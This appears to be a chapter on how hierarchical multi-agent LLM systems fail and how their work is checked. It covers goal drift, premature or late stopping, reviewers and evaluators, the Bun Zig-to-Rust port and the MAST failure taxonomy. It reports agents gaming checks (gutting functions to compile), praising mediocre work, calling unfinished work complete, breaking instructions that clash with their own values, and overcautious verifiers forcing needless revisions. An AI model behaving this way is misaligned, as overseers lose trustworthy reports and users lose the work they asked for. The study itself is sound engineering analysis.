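Agents on long tasks tend to drift, which means that their work gradually departs from its goal. Their reports can then be complete and accurate but describe work that nobody needed. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. Drift is harder to notice than a merge conflict because each step may look reasonable on its own.

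A lead often has good reasons to change its subgoals. For example, if it is looking up the boards of two companies and learns that they have merged, it should stop looking for one of the boards. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general criterion for drift and treats distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation as an open problem.

### Three forms of drift

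A worker can drift from its subtask. During Cursor's browser project, Lin for a time required error-free code before every commit. A single typo could then halt the whole system, and workers left their own tasks to fix irrelevant things. Many tried to fix the same error and got in each other's way. The rule probably caused much of this, because a worker that can't commit until all the code is clean has good reason to look at other agents' errors. Lin dropped the requirement and accepted a small, steady error rate, which meant doing a clean-up pass before any release.

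In other cases the worker continues with a subtask that is no longer useful. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that needed to find several facts in turn to answer a question. Its first search identified the actress it needed, but it searched for the same film three more times instead of moving on. In a system with several agents, a verifier whose job was to reject doubtful answers kept rejecting ones the searchers had already delivered. This sent the searchers into repeated rounds of revision, at the expense of the user's question. Similarly, when Cursor's agents were told to implement the web's specifications, they worked in depth on features that few websites use.

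The lead can also lose the original goal. This form of drift should do the most damage, since workers can carry out every brief correctly and nothing in their reports will show a problem. Detailed cases are hard to find. The agent that lost track of Cursor's browser was working alone, so it was not a lead. Lin reports that a single planner could become overwhelmed by a large project and develop tunnel vision, which is one reason Cursor's planners can create other planners. However, Lin does not describe a particular run in which this happened.

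### Measurements of drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a stock-trading simulation. An agent manages a fund with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. In the version closest to a hierarchy's subgoals, the agent first has to pursue profit, as a step towards that goal, and then switch back once the fund reaches a certain size. The score compares the agent's purchases with those of an agent that had the original goal from the start:

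$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the comparison agent invests in line with the goal, and $\phi_e$ is the share for the agent under test. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift score is 0.2. Another score measures whether the agent fails to sell the stocks it bought while pursuing profit.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no measurable mistakes in its purchases even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. Across the four models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks. So an agent can return to its original goal and still leave the products of an old subgoal in place. In a software project, these might be code or open tasks that no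 longer serve a purpose.

Later models resisted drift much better on their own. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) pressed agents to abandon profit for environmental goals, using news and messages from the fund's stakeholders. Every newer model they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. After a longer run in which GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals properly, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Several other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

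The effect depends on the task. Most models recovered when Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with a queue of emergency-room patients, where the agent had fewer actions to choose from. Both simulations also offered a clear choice between two goals, which real work seldom does. Still, agents in a hierarchy routinely hand work to one another. If a worker has drifted from its subgoal and the lead gives the worker's full trace to a replacement, the replacement may drift in the same way, even if it is a stronger model.

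Some drift follows the models' own preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), three models broke instructions more often when the instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy, and violations tended to increase over time. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift sets in after a median of 73 interactions, but this is much weaker evidence because the figure is projected from a simulation framework, not observed in working agents.

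### Does separating planning from doing help?

Lin explains why single agents drift by comparing a large task to a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the ends of the branches. An agent working alone has to keep the goal, its place in the tree and the details of the current piece in one context window. It may lose track of the goal while concentrating on the piece, or do the piece badly because it is attending to the goal. Cursor's division of roles keeps the details out of the planners' context windows and leaves the workers' windows free for one narrow job. Lin suspects that this division matters more to the system's success than running agents in parallel.

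Cursor's SQLite experiment doesn't test the explanation, because the old and new systems both separated planners from workers, and the old one still went out of control with Grok 4.5. Cursor also had Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 build the database alone. Those runs would have made a useful comparison, but Cursor graded them only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality.

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift because the goal is too far back in the context. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone could not explain the drift. Then they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text. The more of these replies the context contained, the more the agents drifted. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour,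 though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

If copying is the main cause, separating the roles could help for a different reason from Lin's. A planner that has never written code has no long record of coding to imitate. It could still fall into a pattern of its own, such as creating more and more tasks. A short context also does not rule out every kind of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In one, the goal is present but the model loses its connection to the object the goal concerns. In the other, the intention is missing from later contexts, and errors build up even if every context is short.

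Better models also need less separation. Anthropic's March 2026 account of agents that build whole applications describes dividing Claude Opus 4.5's work into "sprints" of one feature each. Anthropic removed the sprints for Opus 4.6, and the coding agent worked coherently for more than two hours without them. It kept the separate planner, which was useful mainly for setting an ambitious enough goal. Without a planner, the coding agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

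### Stopping too early

An agent can have the right goal and still misjudge whether it has reached it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-max had to complete a multi-stage research task. The model stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis but no experiment, and wrote that it was ready for the next instruction.

Some models also rush to finish as they approach what they take to be the limit of their context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that Anthropic had to design the harness around the behavior. In Cursor's early experiments, Lin found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop sooner and take more shortcuts than GPT-5.2. A lead can't easily detect early stopping from a worker's report, since the worker may describe half-finished work as complete.

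The harness can make stopping worse. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared two ways of ending a run. In one, the agent had to report its progress with a marker, and in the other the run ended when the agent made no further tool call. Agents completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks with the marker. Of the runs that used it, 22.7% ended because the marker was missing and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the missing markers may not account for the whole gap, but a stopping rule that depends on the agent's wording is fragile.

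### Stopping too late

Agents also keep working after they have finished the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved coding agents' code after every step and later ran hidden tests on each version. In successful runs by the two models they studied most closely, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the code was first correct, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Newer commercial models did much the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct solution by step 9 and continued for another 10 steps, and GPT-6 Luna continued for 6 steps after its first correct solution.

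Much of this extra work was sensible, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and spent about half to two thirds of the later steps checking the solution. But the extra work also gave them more chances to break a correct solution. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached one, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

Searching has no obvious end point. When Anthropic watched its early research agents step by step, some kept searching after they had enough results. Knowing when to stop is even harder for an agent looking for a source that doesn't exist, because a failed search never proves that the next one will fail too. A budget in the brief solves this crudely by ending the search whether or not the worker has found anything.

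The lead can make the same mistake on a larger scale by starting too many workers. To prevent this, Anthropic's rules of thumb for matching effort to the question allow at most 60 tool calls even for a direct comparison. The lead that started 50 workers for a simple query would have used 150 calls with only three per worker. The rules set no upper limit for complex research.

These rules replace a judgement that models make badly with one that should be easier, namely what kind of question the user has asked. The lead can still misjudge the question. A company's founding date looks like a simple fact to find, but ten calls may be too few if the company arose from several mergers. The lead therefore needs permission to make more calls when the first results conflict.

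The wording of instructions also matters. Lin found GPT-5.6 Sol unusually sensitive to literal and emphasised instructions, and its runs fell into "runaway spirals" unlike anything the other models produced. Lin doesn't describe the spirals or trace them to a particular instruction. An emphatic order to keep creating tasks could conceivably cause them in a model that takes it literally, while another model would treat it as encouragement. Effort rules written for one model may therefore need rewriting for the next.

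### Rewriting, summarising and restarting

The simplest remedy for drift is to keep an agent's notes current. Lin had Cursor's agents frequently rewrite their notes file instead of adding to the end of it. If a file only grows, it keeps every abandoned plan, and the agent has to work out which plan still applies. Rewriting removes the old plans, but it can also remove the reasons for abandoning them, so an agent may later try them again. Cursor also put reminders of the goal in the agents' instructions and encouraged them to question their assumptions. It introduced these measures together, so their separate effects are unknown.

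The context window still fills up when an agent keeps notes, and Anthropic distinguishes two ways of dealing with that. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. In a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, which receives a written account of the current state and the next steps. For example, an agent building a music program might compact two hours of work into a page and continue with its most recent messages still in view. After a reset, the new agent would know only what the written account contained, perhaps that the mixer works, that recording doesn't, and that recording comes next.

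Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean start, and with Sonnet 4.5 it wasn't enough to stop the rushing. Resets did stop it, but they made the software more complicated, used extra tokens and added delays. Anything missing from the written state is also lost to the new agent.

Opus 4.5 largely stopped rushing on its own, so Anthropic removed the resets and relied on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Cursor's agents ran for weeks rather than hours, and in January 2026 they still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision. Run length may explain the difference, but the two companies also used different models and harnesses.

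Both methods require someone to decide what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, compaction can silently erase material and so shift an agent's objective. Anthropic's later system therefore stores a full log outside the context window, and an agent can reread any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. The agent can then recover lost material if it realises that something is missing.

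Menon and colleagues' results suggest another reason to prefer a short written state over a full trace, because a new agent that never sees its predecessor's behaviour has less to copy. They didn't test this, and a written state can also mislead if the drifting agent wrote it. Including the user's original request word for word would at least give the new agent something to compare the state with.

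### A separate judge of completion

A separate model can decide when an agent should stop. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a Claude Code user can set a condition, and a small, fast model checks after every turn whether it holds. If it doesn't, Claude starts another turn. The run also ends if the checking model considers the condition impossible, which can prevent an endless search. Anthropic recommends the feature for work with a verifiable end state, such as moving a module to a new interface until everything compiles and the tests pass.

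For less clear-cut work, the agents can agree beforehand on what "done" means. In Anthropic's application builder, the coding agent and a separate evaluator did this in a written contract before each sprint. The contract for a game-making app's level editor had 27 criteria. The negotiation adds rounds before coding starts, and Anthropic dropped it along with the sprints when it moved to Opus 4.6.

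How well a judge works depends on what it checks. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, interrupted agents on small, artificial data tasks and compared ways of deciding whether they could stop. Of the 66 runs that resumed from an unfinished state, a controller modelled on existing software let 40 stop too early. A model that read the full trace let 18 stop too early, but it also rejected 21 of 66 runs that had started from a finished state.

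The strictest method accepted none of the unfinished runs and rejected none of the finished ones. The agent had to link every part of its answer to a recorded tool result, and ordinary software checked the links and repeated the calculations. This took about 0.9 more turns and 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller. The method requires a list of everything the answer must contain, which is easy to write for company boards and much harder for an essay. It also can't verify that the recorded results are true.

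If an agent's work is judged only at the end, the agent may already have spent hours on the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues therefore tried a supervisor that could step in during a run by adding advice or sending a message back. They tested it on five agents that answered search questions in a fixed order. Without special training, a supervisor that stepped in at every handover lowered the average score from 42.5 to 35.3 out of 100 and raised the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. Such a supervisor can evidently cause the same pointless revision as an overcautious verifier. After reinforcement learning, the supervisor raised the score to 47.8, with 11.9 turns per task.

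## How workers' output is checked

When a lead combines ten reports, it also combines their mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ workers makes a serious error with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the lead catches a share $d$ of these errors. The chance that at least one error survives is

$$1 - (1 - p(1 - d))^n$$

With ten workers and a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one error survives is 40% if nobody checks the output and 12% if the lead catches three quarters of the errors. The same check helps much less in a large hierarchy. With 100 workers, the chance is 72%, and the lead would have to catch about 97.5% of errors to bring that down to 12%.

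Real workers aren't independent, because they usually run on the same model and take their briefs from the same lead. In the extreme case, either all ten make the same error or none does. The chance of at least one error before checking is then 5% instead of 40%. But when an error does occur, all ten reports are wrong in the same way, so the lead can't detect it by comparing them.

The check may not be independent of the work either. A lead that runs on the same model as its workers might catch nearly every miscopied number, yet miss most errors that come from something the model learned wrongly in training. A value of $d$ measured on one kind of error is therefore weak evidence of its value for another. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) allows for correlated errors when calculating how much requiring a second approval reduces mistakes.

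The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a check rejects good work and sends workers back for unnecessary revisions. Shen and colleagues describe an overcautious verifier that does this.

### Agents that grade their own work

The simplest check is to ask a worker to assess its own work. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that agents tend to confidently praise their work, even when it is obviously mediocre to a person. This was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks polished or generic, but agents sometimes showed poor judgement on tasks with verifiable results too.

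Agents tend to grade their own work leniently, so Anthropic used a separate evaluator in its application builder. Separation didn't remove the leniency by itself, because the evaluator is also a language model and tends to be generous to other models' output. But Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

Anthropic had an evaluator grade web pages on coherence, originality, technical execution and usability, instead of asking whether the design was beautiful. The evaluator received examples with detailed scores and opened each page in a browser before grading it. Scores rose over successive rounds and then levelled off. The engineer running the experiment still regularly preferred a version from a middle round to the last one, so the scores only partly matched the engineer's taste.

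For whole applications, the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Anthropic read the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds of this to get reasonable grading. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features that took many clicks to reach.

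Anthropic had a single agent and the full system each build a program for making video games. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable. The full system also had a planner and cost more than 20 times as much, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

How much an evaluator helps depends on the model it checks. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the evaluator an unnecessary expense on tasks the model handled reliably, but it still caught problems on harder ones. In a music program, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. It was less useful for judging how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

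### Reviewers with different information

Cognition uses a separate agent, Devin Review, to check the code that Devin writes. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. The two agents now go back and forth, resolving most bugs before a person looks at the code.

Yan gives two main reasons why Cognition's reviewers work best without the coder's context. First, a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out what the code does by reading it, and may question something the coder accepted because the user asked for it. For instance, if a user asked for an insecure way of storing passwords, the coder might comply, while the reviewer would see only the insecure code. Second, the coder's context window fills up over hours of reading files and fixing errors, so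 the coder may overlook a detail that a reviewer with a nearly empty window will notice.

Jarred Sumner, who created the Bun runtime, explains the same practice differently. He thinks an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, much as a human programmer is. Yan thinks this comparison is misleading, because agents have no egos and any bias they share comes from training. Anthropic's findings on self-praise fit Sumner's explanation better. But a fresh reviewer has a short context and also didn't write the code, so its success doesn't show which matters more. Yan also assumes that training is good enough for shared biases to be minor, and reports no test of this.

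A reviewer without context will sometimes object to things the user wanted. Devin therefore compares the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions, and filters out those that don't apply. Without this step, the agents can loop or do work that nobody requested. The filter could also discard a real bug, and Yan doesn't report how often it does. Yan also doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer misses, so the figures don't give a value for $d$.

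In the Cursor system that rebuilt SQLite, Lin tried to give reviewers different blind spots by varying what they saw and which model they ran on. Some saw a worker's full trace, some only its output, and some only the codebase. A reviewer with the trace could notice that a worker had given up on a failing test, for example, and one reading the whole codebase could notice that two functions did the same job. No kind of reviewer caught everything, but Lin found that kinds with different weaknesses complemented each other.

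A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch three quarters of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch about 94%. With ten workers, adding the second reviewer then lowers the chance that an error survives from 12% to 3%. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 12%.

Lin suspects that this layered review did a lot to keep the quality of the runs high, but has not tested its effect separately. Lin also considers it good value, because reviewing work costs much less than doing it.

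### Compilers, tests and comparisons

A worker's explanation cannot change the result of a mechanical check. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that calls a missing function or uses text where a number is required. It will accept a program that calculates the wrong tax, as long as the code follows the language's rules. A test can catch that error, but only for the incomes it includes.

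Agents can also satisfy an automated check without doing the work. The easiest way to make a broken function compile is to delete its contents. This is one reason to hide the tests from the agents, as Cursor did with SQLite.

In its guide to translating large programs from one programming language to another, Anthropic recommends checking the tests before relying on them. The tests should pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy, because tests that pass on both would also let a broken translation through.

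When agents rewrite a program that has no suitable tests, the old version can serve as the standard. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, used agents to translate an internal tool from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. A separate agent worked on each scenario whose results differed, until all seven matched. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what broke. These tests caught small annoyances that the seven scenarios had missed.

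Krieger treated any change in behaviour as a bug. That makes the comparison easy to automate, but it also preserves the old program's mistakes.

### Translating Bun

The best-documented use of all these checks on a large program is the port of Bun from the language Zig to Rust in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner explains that many of Bun's bugs came from managing memory by hand, since Zig programmers have to write the instructions that release it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

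Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Claude Code scripts did most of a lead's job, dividing the work and starting the agents. Sumner monitored them and had Claude change the scripts when something went wrong.

The port of Bun from Zig to Rust began with a rulebook. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote down the result in a 600-line file, as Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. One rule prohibited agents from replacing Bun's own system for handling files and network connections with standard Rust libraries. A second file recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Agents traced the data through the code to propose each entry, and two reviewers checked each proposal. More reviewers then looked for contradictions between the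 two files, and Sumner also read both files.

The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files. In Sumner's account, one agent translated each file, two reviewers compared the result with the original and the rulebook, and a fourth agent made corrections. In Anthropic's guide, one agent translated three files by the rulebook, another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third used the differences to write new rules. According to the guide, this exposed two critical problems that would otherwise have spread across all the files. The two accounts may describe separate stages of the same trial.

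About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code ran Git commands that set aside or erased each other's changes. Bun's repository was too big to give each of the 64 agents its own copy, so Sumner made four copies with 16 agents each and banned those commands. Sumner also banned the compiler at this stage because it was slow.

Two reviewers checked every translated line before an agent committed it. They couldn't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one bug they caught, Bun asked an outside library to close a connection, but the Rust code released the connection's memory before the library had closed it. The code compiled, but the library would have used the released memory and then released it again.

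None of the translated program worked yet. After agents had split it into about 100 packages and untangled the connections between them, the compiler reported around 16,000 errors. A script sorted the errors by package and file and divided them among groups of agents. In each group, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and another applied the reviewers' corrections.

Some agents took the instruction to make everything compile too literally and replaced the contents of broken functions with placeholders. Others wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Anthropic likewise recommends that, throughout such a project, people respond to a recurring mistake by changing the rules and regenerating the affected files, since correcting each file by hand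 leaves the cause in place.

Once the program compiled and started, Bun's test suite was used to check it. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million separate checks. In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did. On 14 May, 11 days after the port began, it passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor with no tests deleted or skipped, and Sumner merged it.

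### What got past the checks

By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions, which are things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner explains several in detail:

| In Zig | In Rust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A check and the function call inside it ran in every version | The version for users left out both | Live updating broke for some web pages in development |
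| Bun ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text | Bun stopped at the stray byte | Bun crashed when reading that text |
| Bun had room for 8.4 million long filenames | A leftover placeholder cut this to 270,272 | Some real projects crashed |
| Bun processed colour codes before inserting a name | Bun processed them afterwards | The package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr" |

The first of these could escape all three kinds of check. A reviewer comparing the two lines would see the same check and the same function call. The compiler accepted the line, and the function still ran in debug builds. Only someone who knew that Rust removes this type of check from release builds would have seen the problem. The placeholder, by contrast, was a job the agents had left unfinished. A comment beside it said that a later stage would supply the proper value, and apparently no test used enough filenames to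 reveal that this hadn't happened.

The count of 19 comes from before the first stable release. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, but one program doesn't use everything Bun can do. Bun 1.4 came out later that summer, and the notes for the next update, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list at least 12 fixes for regressions in 1.4. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. The notes don't identify which regressions came from the port, and 1.4 also included many new features, so adding these to the 19 would be a mistake.

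Other evidence from use is favourable. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code ships with the new version. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, tested both versions with a script that made the old one use more and more memory. The old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version never went above roughly 118 megabytes in 4,096. A database problem that had reliably frozen the old version also did not occur in Prisma's tests of the Rust version.

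### Outside criticism

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), challenges the reliance on tests. He asks why the Zig version of Bun had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to catch everything, and why anyone should trust it to check a million lines of unreviewed code if it missed those bugs.

This is a good objection to treating a passed test suite as proof that a program is correct, since the suite missed all 19 regressions. But Sumner was using the suite for a narrower purpose, to check that the new version behaved like the old one, and was relying on Rust to prevent memory bugs. Kelley's word "unreviewed" is also accurate only for human review. Two agents reviewed each change, though the value of their reviews is part of the dispute.

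Kelley also argues that Bun could have had fewer bugs in Zig if its developers had spent more time removing them, and that some improvements credited to the port had little to do with Rust. The smaller program size came partly from engineering that the team could have done in Zig, and Zig already supported the compiler feature behind the speed gain. Sumner writes that the team constantly tested the Zig version with automatically generated inputs, but Kelley says the team told Zig's developers that it did no such testing. Neither is neutral, since Sumner's employer sells the model that did the port, and Kelley's relationship with Bun had broken down.

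In May, the programmer Jiacai Liu (2026) worried that, because no human had fully read the port's 6,755 commits, an engineer facing a strange failure six months later might have to debug a system that nobody had ever understood. Sumner answers that the Rust code follows the old Zig code so closely that anyone who understands one will understand the other, which wouldn't be true of a redesigned program.

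The compiler's protection also has gaps, because Rust lets programmers mark passages as "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its memory rules. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), written by AI a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such passages. By July, they made up about 4% of the code. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out a worse problem, that some code labelled safe could still lead to memory errors. Miri, a tool that detects such errors, would find them only if someone wrote a test that triggered them. Another commenter thought mislabelling was reasonable in a first translation, as long as the team corrected it later.

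AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing the trial, the reviewers and the successive tests. Gergely concludes more narrowly that a similar project needs an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well. Few companies have both. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks that saying the agents merely had an old program to copy undersells the achievement, because AI can build complex software whenever someone can build a way to verify it. For a new feature, though, building that verification may be most of the work.

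### When all work passes one gate

A check that all work must pass can hold up every worker. At the peak of Cursor's browser project, with about 1,000 commits an hour, a single agent checking them one after another would have had 3.6 seconds for each. If each review took two minutes, Cursor would have needed 34 reviewers working at once to keep up.

Adding reviewers helps when each can judge a change in isolation. The integrator that Lin removed from the browser project had a harder job, because it was meant to both control quality across the whole program and handle merges. Each merge changes the code that the next one has to fit, so several integrators would have had to coordinate.

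Lin temporarily required every commit to be free of errors, which created a similar bottleneck even though no single reviewer checked all the work. After Lin dropped the rule, workers could leave errors outside their own tasks for other agents to fix.

The number of errors in the code at any moment depends on how fast they appear and how long they last. If 5% of 1,000 commits an hour introduce an error, and agents fix each one after half an hour on average, the code contains about 25 errors at a time. A week at that rate would produce 8,400 errors, but a final pass would need to fix only the last 25 or so. These figures are illustrative, as Lin doesn't publish any. For the final pass, Lin suggests that an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up on a separate branch while the other agents keep working.

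This works for errors that agents notice, such as code that doesn't compile. A wrong calculation that looks plausible may go unnoticed all week, and other agents may build on it. By July, Lin was warning that errors accumulate in long runs and that the system has to correct small mistakes before later work depends on them. Cursor's layered reviewers look for such mistakes during the run.

How long a check takes also affects when to run it. Krieger's agents ran the TypeScript compiler after every piece of work, because it took seconds. Sumner's compiler took minutes, so in the Bun port it didn't run until agents had translated everything. Anthropic recommends a compromise for the later stages, in which a single program collects the agents' fixes, rebuilds the software once and reruns the affected tests. If a build takes five minutes, 64 agents taking turns would need more than five hours,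 while a single build can cover all their fixes. But when a batch fails, someone has to work out which fix caused the failure.

A check can safely wait until the final pass only if mistakes can still be undone then, as with code on a separate branch. If a worker is going to email customers or delete their records, the check has to come before the action, even if other workers have to wait.

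## How often each failure occurs and where it starts

Most of the failures described above come from single projects or tests of one weakness, so they don't show which kinds are common. To count how often each kind occurs, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven systems working on programming, mathematics and general questions. Their paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorts the failures into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

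### The Berkeley count

Six experts first read 150 traces from five of the systems, without a list of failures to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. They noted whatever went wrong, compared cases across systems and grouped similar ones until further reading turned up nothing new.

Three annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds. In each round they separately labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements, and reworded, merged or dropped types that had caused confusion. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged κ = 0.88. This measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for lucky agreement:

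$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each marked a failure in a random 10% of traces, they would still agree on 82% of traces, because both would usually mark nothing. Kappa would then be 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1. A value of 0.88 is high, but the annotators had just settled their differences over similar traces, and they used only 15 traces in total. The result shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions identify the causes of failure.

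OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the whole collection, using the definitions and some labelled examples. In a test, its labels matched human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures people had marked, and about one in six of its marks was wrong.

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| System design | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
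| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Coordination | Restarting a conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| Coordination | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| Coordination | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| Coordination | Withholding important information | 0.85% |
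| Coordination | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Coordination | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| Verification | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. The share of runs with a given failure can be far higher. When ChatDev ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, its agents repeated steps in 96 of 100 runs.

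Withheld and ignored information together make up less than 3% of the failures, which seems low given how much a worker's report can leave out. These losses are hard to see in a trace, because a judge has to know what the worker should have mentioned, whereas a repeated step is visible in the trace itself.

The group names are partly interpretation. Repeating a finished step, for example, could come from a badly designed system or a weak model, and a single agent can do it too. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that models contribute, but argue that better design would prevent many of these failures. Their strongest evidence is how much the failures differ between systems that use the same model. With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 runs and stopped too early in one, while MetaGPT's agents failed to recognise when to stop in three runs and stopped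 too early in 47.

Four of the seven systems have a lead: Magentic-One, the coding system HyperAgent, the general assistant OpenManus, and a system for AppWorld (a set of simulated apps) in which a supervisor directs one agent per app. The other three are ChatDev, MetaGPT and MathChat, in which two agents solve a mathematics problem together. The systems with a lead supplied only 285 of the traces, or 17%, while those without one supplied 1,357. The table therefore describes teams of agents in general much better than it describes hierarchies. The hierarchies also differed from one another; for example, AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, while OpenManus's tended to repeat steps.

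The models are also old. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, and most of the other runs used versions of GPT-4o. Another 200 runs used CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, and had about seven labelled failures each, compared with 2.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Because the table counts failures, each run by CodeLlama, the weakest model, affects the shares most.

### Repairing ChatDev

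To test whether the categories help developers, Cemri and colleagues made two changes to ChatDev, keeping GPT-4o as the model. In some traces, the chief product officer agent had ended a discussion before the chief executive's requirements were settled. For the first change, they rewrote the role descriptions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and they told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases. The success rate on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

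The second change let ChatDev return a program for revision, instead of passing through each phase once, until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every review comment had been dealt with or a fixed number of rounds had passed. This raised the success rate to 40.6%. The three rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 working programs out of 32, so the gains are encouraging but rest on very few cases. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems that ChatDev already mostly solved, the rate rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

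A similar attempt on MathChat, which split the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, raised accuracy from 84% to 89% with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

Developers also can't assume that the most frequent failure is the one to fix first, because successful runs contained labelled failures too, especially poor checks. Cemri and colleagues found that some types, such as withholding information, occurred almost only in failed runs, but for ChatDev and MetaGPT that finding appears to be based on one run each. To find out what ruined a task, someone has to trace the failure back through the run.

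### Which mistake to blame

In one AppWorld run, the agent for the phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask for it and kept trying to log in with the wrong username, so the task failed. MAST classifies this as withheld information, though it could equally be classified as the supervisor's failure to ask.

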